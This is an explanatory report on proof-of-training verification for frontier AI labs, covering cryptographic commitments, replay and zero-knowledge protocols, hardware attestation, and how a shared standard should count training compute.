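# A shared proof-of-training standard for AI labs: what adoption requires and why voluntary verification needs broad participation

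## What is a proof of training?

A proof of training is evidence, together with a procedure for checking it, that lets an outsider test a company's claims about how it trained an AI model, such as the amount of computing power, the data and the settings it used. Under a shared standard, every lab (an organisation that trains frontier models, the most capable of their time) would produce this evidence in the same form, so that a regulator, customer or competitor could check every lab's claims in the same way.

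Work on proof of training so far consists mostly of proposals, plus some experiments on models far smaller than those covered by current rules. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), write that no technical means of checking claims about training exists today and that enforcement of those rules relies on self-reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates verification proposals by feasibility, puts the main schemes for proving training under "requires R&D".

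### A legal limit and a lab's word

US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for runs mainly on biological data (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs, and training compute is the total number of these operations in a run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

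Under that order, a lab could have used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and reported nothing, saying that the data was ordinary text. This compute would have been one-twentieth of the upper threshold and fifty times the lower one, so the lab's duty to report would have depended entirely on what was in the data. The regulator would have had only the lab's word for the data and the compute figure, as would a rival lab that had held back from similar work out of caution. The order is no longer in force, but the EU AI Act still sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ FLOP for models with "systemic risk", and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that it also relies on self-reporting.

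A regulator mostly cannot check claims about training by examining the finished model. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that the data statistics California's AB 2013 asks developers to publish, such as the rough number of training examples and whether they include copyrighted or personal material, are too general to verify with access to the model alone. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury audited 61 claims from 12 model developers and could directly verify 21% of them from what the developers had released. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six of them in binding law, and found that the party being evaluated usually does the evaluation itself. Labs also have a motive to be less than truthful, because careful development takes time that they don't have in a race,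 as Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process*.

### The parts of a proof

In this example, the lab is the prover, the party that makes a claim about its training, and the regulator is the verifier, the party that checks the claim. A rival lab, an auditor or a foreign government could also be the verifier.

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, billions of them in a large model. Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at each step, after the model processes a small batch of data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through. Labs already save checkpoints in case a run crashes, but the files are large. One checkpoint of the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes.

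The training transcript records the whole run: the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The settings include the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the random seed (the number from which the software generates its "random" choices). *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) gives a small example, in which a 124-million-weight version of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 was trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. With the transcript, a verifier can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next, and check whether the result is close to the saved one.

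A transcript is only useful if the lab cannot rewrite it later, and that is the job of a commitment. A hash function turns any file, however large, into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, a change to a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. If a lab publishes the hash of its dataset on 1 March and hands the dataset to an auditor in September, the auditor can hash it again and confirm that it is the file from March. In the design that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, the lab would publish one combined value before training begins:

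h = H( H(architecture) ‖ R(data) ‖ R(initial weights) )

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining strings end to end. R is a Merkle root, a hash made by combining the hashes of many separate pieces in a tree. It lets the lab later reveal one document and show that it belonged to the dataset, while keeping the rest private.

A commitment shows that a record has not changed since a certain date, but it doesn't show that the record is true, because a lab can also commit to a false one. Committing to the data and settings before training helps because, as Shavit notes, the lab does not yet know what weights training will produce, so it cannot tailor a false record to fit them.

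### Proof of learning, of training data, of training transcript

Researchers have set out three versions of the problem, and they differ mainly in who is trying to cheat.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) aims to settle who trained a model. Its main case is theft, in which someone copies a model's weights and claims to be its owner. The true owner can show a transcript, which the thief would have to forge. The other case is a company that outsources training to machines it does not control and wants to know that they did the work. The paper assumes that the thief has the final weights, the model's design and even the full dataset, but not the random choices made during the original run. A forgery counts as successful only if it takes less computing than the real training did. That limit is sensible for an ownership dispute, since a thief who has to use as much computing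 as the owner did has little reason to steal.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud instead define a proof of training data, which shows what a model was trained on. Here the party that might cheat is the lab itself. The verifier must accept the lab's true dataset with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject any other dataset with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where both δs are small. The rejection guarantee must hold against any computationally feasible forgery, even one that takes more compute than the original training run.

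A few months earlier, Shavit had posed a slightly wider problem, the proof of training transcript, which covers the settings as well as the data. The verifier's check should take at most time J, and no method should reliably forge a substantially different transcript in less than time F. A good scheme has a small J and a very large F. Shavit left finding a secure, efficient solution to later work, and Choi and colleagues describe their own tests as heuristics without a proof of security.

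Catching a lab is harder than catching a thief for two reasons. First, a thief has to invent a whole training history, but a lab already has the true one and can alter only the incriminating part. Second, a lab may be willing to spend more than the original run cost. Shavit gives the example of a developer who would pay double to carry out a forbidden run undetected, which is plausible if the forbidden model is valuable enough. Verification must also rule out crude tricks, such as training a model on forbidden data and then declaring the finished weights to be its random starting point. Both papers would therefore require the lab to generate its starting weights from a short seed by a public method, so that the verifier can regenerate them.

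In this report, "proof of training" means any evidence and procedure that lets an outsider check how a lab trained a model, whether the check concerns data, compute, settings or all of them. The term also has other uses. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to ownership schemes of the kind that Jia and colleagues started, with a patent office or a court as the verifier. Some blockchain projects use it for systems in which participants earn rewards by training models instead of solving number-guessing puzzles, as Bitcoin miners do.

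### A cheat who fears being caught

Shavit and Choi et al. both assume a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that would gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it expects to keep appearing compliant. This assumption allows the verifier to rely on imperfect tests. Suppose a lab gains g from an undetected violation and loses L if the verifier catches it, which happens with probability p. The lab benefits from cheating on average only if (1 − p)g is greater than pL. The chance of detection needed to cancel that advantage is 10% if the loss is nine times the gain, and 90% if the gain is nine times the loss.

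Cheating is also riskier because the lab has to commit to its transcript without knowing which checks the verifier will run. Shavit compares this secrecy to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which does not disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

The weak spot is L, the loss a lab faces if it is caught. A regulator can impose fines or bring criminal charges, and a lab that refuses inspection draws suspicion, much as a company does when it turns away its financial auditor. In a voluntary scheme with no legal penalties, a lab mostly risks its reputation, so a modest chance of discovery won't deter a lab that doubts anyone would notice or care.

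### What a transcript can and cannot support

If a verifier can establish that a transcript is authentic, it can check several kinds of claim against it:

- **Compute.** The size of the model and the number of steps give the total FLOP, which the verifier can compare with a legal threshold.
- **Data.** This could be a claim that code for cyberattacks was absent, or that safety-related examples were present. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier over a sample of the committed data and proving that the flagged share stays below a limit. The claim is then only as good as the classifier.
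- **Settings and procedure**, for instance what fraction of the steps used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or that the lab skipped that phase altogether.
- **Test results.** The verifier can run agreed benchmarks on the final weights and know that it is testing the model the transcript describes.

Rules can also combine these. One of Shavit's examples is a cap on benchmark performance that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute on reinforcement learning for writing code.

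Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a check using much less compute than the original training will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few items. It is therefore far easier to support a claim of "not mainly biological data" than one of "no biological data". Their method also cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). Nor does it apply to reinforcement learning, where the data is generated during the run and the lab cannot commit to it beforehand. This gap matters more each year because labs rely on reinforcement learning for a growing share of their best models' capabilities.

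A transcript cannot show that a model is safe or that the lab trained no other model. A lab may follow every declared step and still produce a model that behaves badly, and a benchmark score covers only what the benchmark measures. Paris and colleagues worry that technical verification will earn misplaced trust for this sort of reason, since dishonest developers can exploit whatever the procedure leaves out. *Position* (2026), which argues for technical standards in AI governance, makes a narrower case for verification, which is that cryptographic records do not keep bad inputs out but let people prove a false claim false instead of only disputing it. Showing that the lab trained no other model would require an account of all its chips, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) treats preventing undeclared computing as a separate goal from checking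 declared work.

### Three settings for the same evidence

A proof of training has to meet the highest standard in agreements between states, because the prover may be a government with skilled hackers and influence over its own chip suppliers, and the verifier may be its rival. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that such agreements have usually been credible because of the checks negotiated alongside them. They cite the IAEA's inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and contrast them with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without a verification regime. Even the outline of such checks is incomplete for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification for international agreements, leaves open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

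A verifier enforcing domestic regulation has the legal power to demand records, send inspectors and punish lies, so it can accept a weaker technical proof than a rival state would.

Labs could start with voluntary disclosure, which needs no treaty or statute. Shavit suggested in 2023 that responsible companies publish hashed transcripts of their large runs and help one another check them, partly to show that it can be done and to build momentum towards an industry standard. The nearest working example is an academic system described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026). It writes a tamper-evident public record as a model trains and lets readers query whether a given text was in the training data. Liu and Sharma offer it to researchers through a public leaderboard, to address machine-learning results that nobody can reproduce. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion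 weights. The largest Llama 3.1 model is about 200 times the size of the biggest model they tested.

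## How well can training be proved today, and at what cost?

The most direct way to check a training transcript is to repeat the whole run and compare the resulting weights. Choi and colleagues reject this as impractical because a government that checked every lab this way would need as much computing power as all the labs combined. The weights also would not match exactly, because the chips in a large run add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. Practical methods therefore check only part of the run or rely on special equipment. They differ in cost, in how much the lab has to reveal, and in whose equipment the verifier has to trust.

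### The Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud protocol

The protocol that Choi and colleagues published in 2023 combines three checks. It starts before training, when the lab computes its random seed from its own data:

s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r )

Each d is one item of training data, H is a public hash function, and r is a 32-bit number the lab picks so it can run several experiments on the same data. Two public generators then turn the seed s into the starting weights and the order in which the data enters training. If the lab changed a single bit of one document, the seed would change and the new order would be unrelated to the old one. So if the checkpoints fit the declared order much better than a random order, the verifier has good evidence that the declared dataset is the real one. The verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes, without the documents. The last items in the shuffled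 order stay out of training and later serve as a comparison set.

For the second check, the verifier repeats the training from one checkpoint, Wᵢ₋₁, to the next. It compares its own result, Ŵᵢ, with the checkpoint Wᵢ that the lab saved:

error = |Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ| / ½( |Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁| + |Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁| )

The vertical bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. The top of the fraction is how far the repeat ended from the saved checkpoint, and the bottom is how far training moved the weights over the segment, averaged over the two versions. If training moved the weights by 10 units and the repeat ended 0.2 units away, the error would be about 0.02. A segment passes if the error stays below a tolerance ε in nearly every repeat. The tolerance must be large enough for honest labs to pass but small enough to catch false records. To choose it, the verifier can run the same segment several times and measure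 how much the results vary from hardware noise alone.

Retraining a segment of a training run gives strong evidence about that segment but takes as much compute as the original training did for it. Choi and colleagues' main test run had 18 segments, so each segment the verifier retrained would add about 5.6% to the compute used for training.

The third check is cheap enough to apply to every segment. It relies on the fact that a language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, and the protocol defines memorisation of a text d by a checkpoint W as:

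M(d, W) = average loss on the held-out texts − loss on d

M is the model's average loss on held-out texts minus its loss on a text d, so if those losses are 3.2 and 3.0, M is 0.2. The verifier computes M for a small sample of each segment's data at the checkpoints before and after that segment. If the lab reported its data truthfully, M should rise sharply at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the text and then fall slowly.

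The verifier can use the same measurements to estimate how much declared data the lab left out. It first measures the jump for held-out texts, which the lab never trained on, and finds the level that the lowest tenth of them fall below. Few texts from an honest segment should fall below that level. If the lab skipped half of a segment, the skipped texts would behave like held-out ones, so a tenth of them, or 5% of the segment, would fall below it. Dividing the share of a segment's texts below the level by one-tenth therefore gives an upper limit on the fraction skipped. A high result doesn't prove that the lab skipped anything, but the verifier can use it to choose which segments to retrain.

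### What the 2023 tests found

The main experiments used the small GPT-2 run described earlier, on four Nvidia A40 chips. The run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. One H100 at full speed could do that in under two hours. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly six million times as much.

Choi and colleagues also looked for the memorisation effect in Pythia, a family of open models whose developer, EleutherAI, published the exact order of the training data. They used versions with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The effect grew stronger with model size, which is encouraging for use on larger models. It seemed weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

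On GPT-2, the memorisation test used only 1% of the declared data to detect checkpoints that had not come from training on that data. Across 20 random seeds, it also distinguished segments trained on all the claimed data from segments in which the researchers had skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of it.

Undeclared extra data was harder to find. The memorisation test missed it, because a verifier can only test texts that it knows about. Retraining a segment revealed the additions, both when the researchers added 50% more data from the same source and when they added 5% from a different source, code from GitHub. But the verifier has to pick a segment that contains extra data. If nine of the 18 segments did, retraining three at random would hit at least one of them about 90% of the time. If only one did, the chance would be 17%. A large addition also causes an unusually big change in the weights, which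 helps the verifier choose, but a modest addition to a few segments can go undetected.

The paper's often-quoted figure for verification, 1.3% of training compute, is a calculation that assumes the verifier samples 1% of the data and that running a model takes a third as much compute as training it. One pass over the sample then takes about 0.33% of training compute, so 1.3% covers about four passes. The figure excludes retraining, the only one of the three checks that finds undeclared data. A verifier that also retrained three of the 18 segments would use about 18% of the original compute.

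The lab also has to give the verifier its data, code and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. The verifier needs hardware that can closely reproduce the lab's training, which is a problem if the lab uses its own chips or a cluster that the verifier can't afford. Choi and colleagues suggest that the lab could rerun a chosen segment itself, saving checkpoints more often, and that the verifier could repeat this process until the remaining piece is small enough to check. They leave this for future work, along with reinforcement learning, which the protocol does not cover.

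### Replay methods since 2023

Later systems also repeat a random part of the run, but change who repeats it and when. In the largest test, Liu and Sharma's software fingerprints the weights at every update, adds each fingerprint to a signed chain of records, and replays a random 1% of the updates during training. It can therefore catch undeclared data that the memorisation test misses, and nobody has to store a long series of checkpoints for the verifier. If a trainer altered 100 updates, the chance that none would be replayed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With 500 altered updates, the chance falls below 1%.

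In a test on a model with 2.02 billion weights split across two GPUs, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. A 19% increase is a lot for a lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run. The overhead might be lower on a large cluster, because the software does much of its work while the chips wait for data from each other, but a two-GPU test can't show whether it is.

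Security is the bigger doubt, because the program that signs the records runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's output, copy its code or modify it undetected. They protect the program by obfuscation, which means scrambling it so that it is hard to analyse. That may be enough for an academic leaderboard, but a frontier lab with a strong reason to cheat could put far more effort into breaking it.

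Other systems make different assumptions about trust. *OVIG* (2026) covers the case where a customer pays a provider to train a model. A committee replays randomly chosen intervals of the training, and the provider is paid only if all of them pass. The customer must publish the initial model, the dataset and the settings, which a frontier lab is unlikely to accept. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), a platform trains the model and signs a record of the inputs and outputs, so the verifier must trust the platform's operator. The platform handles only tables and images so far.

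*SciCheck* (2026), a system for scientific research, reduces the storage that replay needs. The researcher commits to the checkpoints of each epoch (one pass through the data), then keeps only the segments that the verifier draws for checking. The paper also gives a reason for caution in this field: after Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning in 2021, other researchers showed that a cheat could pass its replay check for less than honest training costs. Choi and colleagues designed their protocol to catch the attacks known by 2023, and they do not claim it will catch new ones.

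### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A lab could use one to prove that training on a committed dataset with committed settings produced a particular set of weights, without showing the verifier the data, settings or weights. This would remove the confidentiality problem of the 2023 protocol, and the verifier would not need a matching cluster.

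Proving training is expensive. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it as substantially harder than proving inference (running a finished model), because training lasts a long time, each step depends on the one before, and much of it is random. The most advanced results concern LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on while the large base model stays fixed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls it the natural starting point for that reason. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the proving time of the first system for such fine-tuning at about 250 seconds per step on a model with 13 billion weights. They also cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that earlier zero-knowledge methods would multiply the cost of frontier training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion.

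*zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long a proof of training would take for 14 model configurations with up to 13 billion weights. It does this by timing individual operations on artificial data and adding up the times, rather than timing complete proofs. Of the earlier proof-of-training systems in its comparison, the only one with public code handles logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model.

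A lab can also spend less by proving a narrower claim. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a proof that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. The cost doesn't grow with the number of training steps, but a regulator couldn't tell from the score alone how much compute the lab had used.

### The June 2026 design

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the figure of 500,000 comes from two unnecessary features of earlier systems. Those systems prove every operation, and they first convert the model's arithmetic into whole-number arithmetic that suits the cryptography. The conversion adds overhead and also weakens verification, because the proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. The new design proves a random sample of the operations, in the chips' own arithmetic.

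The lab first publishes the combined hash of its data, starting weights and architecture. The auditor then picks random items from the committed dataset, and the lab runs one training step on them and proves that it ran the step correctly. Without this proof, the hash would only record what the lab intended to do.

At every training step, the lab's chips hash six intermediate results in each layer of the model and publish the hashes in a chain. Because these hashes come from the lab, the design adds a second record from a network tap, an auditor-owned device that hashes the traffic between servers. Servers in a large run have to exchange results at every step, so the number of exchanges the tap records should match the number of steps the lab declared. The tap does not cover traffic between chips inside the same server. Early adopters could use the lab's existing network cards to produce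 this record instead, but this requires trusting the cards' maker.

Once part of the chain is fixed, the auditor picks a step at random and asks the lab to prove it. The lab loads the weights for that step, repeats the calculation on its own chips, and feeds the intermediate numbers into a public checking program. The program confirms that the numbers match the published hashes and that the arithmetic connecting them is right. It runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves a program ran correctly without revealing its inputs. The auditor receives only the proof, which is about 200 kilobytes.

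Most of the arithmetic in training is the multiplication of large matrices (tables of numbers). Freivalds' algorithm is a quick way to check whether A times B equals C. The verifier multiplies both sides by a random column of numbers and compares the results. This works for exact numbers, but AI chips round theirs, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different answer, and the check would reject honest results. The design instead has the auditor sample 4,605 entries of each result. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that all 4,605 are correct is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. For Llama 3.1 405B, this sampling makes the proof of one step roughly 100,000 times smaller than a proof of every operation. The auditor would need more samples to find errors that affect a smaller share of the entries.

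Each proof can also carry a running total of compute:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + compute used in step t, with F(t) ≤ the declared limit

If a lab committed to a limit of, say, 10²⁵ FLOP, it could not produce a valid proof for a step that went over it. Large violations of a compute limit take few checks to find. If a lab trained on α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks of the inputs would reveal this with probability 1 − 1/α^Q. Seven checks are enough for 99% confidence if the lab used twice the declared data, and 49 if it used 10% more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that an audit limited to compute would cost $15,000 to $25,000. An audit guarding against any kind of cheating, with 500 to 1,000 proofs of full steps, would cost $7 million to $14 million.

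### Measured and estimated costs

For a $100 million run of a model like Llama 3.1 405B, the paper estimates an overhead of 2–10%, and it expects a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, around the middle of 2029. The components of the estimate have different kinds of support:

| Component | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing exactly repeatable results | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs, then applied to 405 billion |
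| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for software not yet optimised; the current version adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Challenges and proofs | about 0.33% | Estimated from an assumed proving speed |
| Storing recent weights | under 0.1% | Estimated |

The largest overhead comes from making training repeatable. The checks work only if the lab can reproduce its numbers exactly, so its chips have to add numbers in a fixed order, which slows training. In the measurements, a training step on sequences of 2,048 tokens went from 532 to 540 milliseconds, an increase of 1.6%. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, it went from 1,130 to 1,222 milliseconds, or 8.2%. The overhead grew with sequence length, so it could exceed 8.2% for labs that train on longer sequences.

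The tests also used a simple way of dividing the model among the chips. Frontier labs usually combine several methods, including tensor parallelism, in which chips in the same server share the work of each layer. When Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues forced repeatable results with tensor parallelism, the speed of communication between the chips fell by at least 64%. They say this could make each training step take 6–10% longer, though they expect a smaller increase when the chips can calculate and communicate at the same time. They propose custom software to remove the slowdown.

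The proofs are a small part of the budget but the least tested part of the design. The paper assumes that one GPU can process about a million elementary constraints (the units of work in a proof) per second, which it says may be optimistic. At that rate, a proof of one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. The budget for a run of 100,000 steps includes only ten of these proofs, plus about 10,600 smaller checks.

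No one yet knows whether the method works for training. The paper lists 13 unsolved problems and rates one as the riskiest: a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each weight should change. No one had demonstrated this for a full language model in the chips' native arithmetic. The paper proposes starting with a model of a million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, the protocol will need a redesign. In *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a Manifund request for funding to continue the work, one of the three researchers writes that the most likely failure is finding only secure protocols that cost too much or affordable ones that are open to attack.

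Both the 2–10% figure and the factor of 500,000 are therefore estimates. The new estimate is plausible mainly because sampling removes most of the work, but no one has yet run the complete system.

The design also leaves out much of current practice. It covers dense models, which use every weight for each token, but not mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or training runs spread over several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the design could be extended to these cases without being replaced. Until that happens, a lab could prove at most the first phase of training, and only for some types of model.

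Honest labs would also fail some checks, because chips sometimes return a wrong number without any warning. Large clusters have about one of these silent errors per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, at about ten million GPU-hours, would contain 100 to 1,000 of them. The auditor would need to distinguish these errors from tampering, which is another of the 13 open problems.

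### Secure chips and neutral clusters

Hardware attestation relies on a secret key and a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the maker builds into a chip. The protected area uses the key to sign a statement of which code the chip ran. The verifier can check the signature without seeing the data or repeating any of the training. This might be enough for a regulator that already trusts the chip's maker.

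Verification that relies on trusted chips is a weaker basis for an agreement between rival states. Only a few companies make suitable chips, and each side would suspect the other's government of tampering with them. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon. The circuit layout stayed the same, and the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that designing new AI chips for verification would take six to ten years.

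A neutral cluster is a separate set of computers where the verifier can replay parts of a run without taking the lab's secrets away. Choi and colleagues suggested a cluster that both sides trust and that is cut off from all networks. Cankaya's working draft, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to avoid relying on any chip that both sides must trust. It places at least three small clusters inside the lab's data centre, one trusted by the lab, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same records and repeat the same calculation, and a result is released only if all three match. The verifier otherwise receives only hashes. The two sides need to jointly inspect only simple optical parts, such as one-way links and glass splitters that copy a signal.

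To protect against a compromised AI chip, each cluster pairs its fast processors with a small, simple computer that holds the lab's claimed answer. The fast processors receive the inputs but never the claimed answer, so they can only match it by doing the calculation.

Cankaya's design could arrive sooner than new chips because most of its parts already exist, but it needs guards, cameras and inspections for as long as it operates. It is also better suited to monitoring finished models than to monitoring training, which would require taps on the much busier links between AI chips or a single guarded perimeter around the whole cluster. Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya invites engineers to point out errors in the draft.

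The measurements behind all these methods come from GPT-2, Pythia, OPT-13B (a 2022 Meta model), a 7-billion-parameter Llama, and Liu and Sharma's own models, none of which is a 2026 frontier model.

| Method | What it proves | Largest scale shown | Cost | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and retraining (Choi and colleagues) | The declared data produced the weights, apart from small differences | 124 million weights; memorisation effect up to 1 billion | 1.3% of training compute (calculated), plus retraining | The verifier, with the lab's data, code and weights |
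| Replay during training (Liu and Sharma) | Which data the updates used, with no undeclared updates | 2.02 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory (measured) | The signing program on the lab's machine |
| Earlier zero-knowledge proofs | Each step of a LoRA fine-tuning run | 13 billion weights, single steps | About 250 seconds of proving time per step | The cryptography |
| Sampled zero-knowledge proofs (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Claims about compute, procedure and data in the first phase of training | No complete test; repeatability measured at 7 billion weights | 2–10% of training cost (estimated) | The cryptography and the network tap |
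| Secure chips built for verification | A chip ran the declared code | Not yet built | Six to ten years of development (estimated) | The chip's maker and its suppliers |
| Neutral clusters (Cankaya) | Replayed samples match the recorded traffic | Design only | Under 10% of hardware cost (target) | Each side's own computers, plus guards and inspectors |

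## What would a shared standard have to specify?

A shared standard would have to specify how to count operations. Suppose two labs train identical models and report their compute honestly, but Lab A reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Lab B reports 4 × 10²⁴. An AI chip mostly multiplies pairs of numbers and adds each result to a running total. Lab A counts each multiplication and addition as two operations, while Lab B counts them together as one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, counts two, to match how the industry usually reports chip speed, but labs don't have to.

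The labs' transcripts could be just as hard to compare. Lab A might save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, along with the optimizer state (running averages that many training methods use to decide the next change to the weights). Lab B might save only the weights, every 5,000 steps. A verifier could rerun a segment of Lab A's training, but for Lab B it would have to guess the optimizer state, and its result would drift from the saved checkpoint even though Lab B did nothing wrong. Labs need to agree on these choices before training starts because they can't record the missing data afterward.

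### Counting compute

A lab can estimate training compute by putting the model's size and the amount of data into a formula, or by multiplying the time its chips ran by their speed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body of AI labs, accepts both methods but calls the formula more precise. Here is how an invented run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would look under five different rules:

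| Counting rule | Reported FLOP |
|---|---|
| Formula, with a multiply-and-add as two operations | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Formula, with a multiply-and-add as one operation | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Formula, plus repeated calculations that save memory | 1.07 × 10²⁵ |
| Formula, plus three abandoned versions of 10²⁴ each | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip time at peak speed, when the chips averaged 40% of it | 2 × 10²⁵ |

The highest figure is five times the lowest, and the EU's threshold of about 10²⁵ lies between them.

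A verifier can check whether the two methods' results agree, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the table, the formula and the chip time imply that the chips worked at 40% of peak speed, which is normal for a large run. If the figure were 10%, the verifier could ask what else the chips were doing. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* points out that rival states would need some outside check of this kind before they could rely on a compute limit in a treaty.

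The Frontier Model Forum would leave out the repeated calculations in the third row. To save memory, labs often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Repeating all of them adds about a third to the computation but nothing to the model's abilities, so excluding them makes sense for a measure meant to track capability. The Forum also accepts any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. A lab that used 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore report 9.9 × 10²⁴ and fall below a limit of 10²⁵.

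Leaving out abandoned versions is harder to justify. The Forum excludes them because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. But a lab that trains 20 versions and keeps the best has learned from the other 19, and under this rule it would report only a twentieth of the compute. On the other hand, counting every failed experiment would make a model look more capable because its developers made more mistakes.

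*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that unclear counting rules could create loopholes. It proposes seven principles meant to leave labs less room for gaming, avoid discouraging them from reducing risks, and let different companies and jurisdictions apply the same rules. Official rules can also change quickly. The law firm Orrick compared the European Commission's draft guidelines on general-purpose models with the final version of 18 July 2025 and found that the Commission had changed its position on several points (*EU Commission*, 2025). A compute report should therefore state which version of a rule it follows.

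A standard should not discourage safety work, but that is difficult to turn into a rule. If safety testing counted towards a limit, a lab close to the limit would have a reason to do less of it, but exempting safety work would give the lab a reason to label ordinary training as safety work. The two can overlap, since training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful.

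Erben and colleagues would by default count all computation that contributes directly to changes in a deployed model's weights, and allow exclusions only on clear criteria. Itemised reports would make many disputes about what to count less important. If a lab listed its main run, repeated calculations, abandoned versions and safety work separately, a regulator in Brussels and one in California could add up different lines of the same report. Governments would not need to agree on which lines to count, as long as the labs agreed on what each line means.

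### The teacher's compute

Distillation is the clearest example of a loophole. A lab trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" on the teacher's outputs. Suppose the student's training takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the teacher's took 5 × 10²⁴. A lab that reports only the student's training would be well under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, even though the total for both models, 1.1 × 10²⁵, is over it.

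Generating the teacher's outputs also takes compute. At two operations per weight per token, a teacher with 100 billion weights would use about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, raising the total to 1.12 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists all three sources of compute and notes that policies typically count only the student's training. The omission can be large. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

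The Forum's brief doesn't mention distillation. It counts separately trained models as separate unless the developer later trains them together, so a lab could read it as permission to leave the teacher model out.

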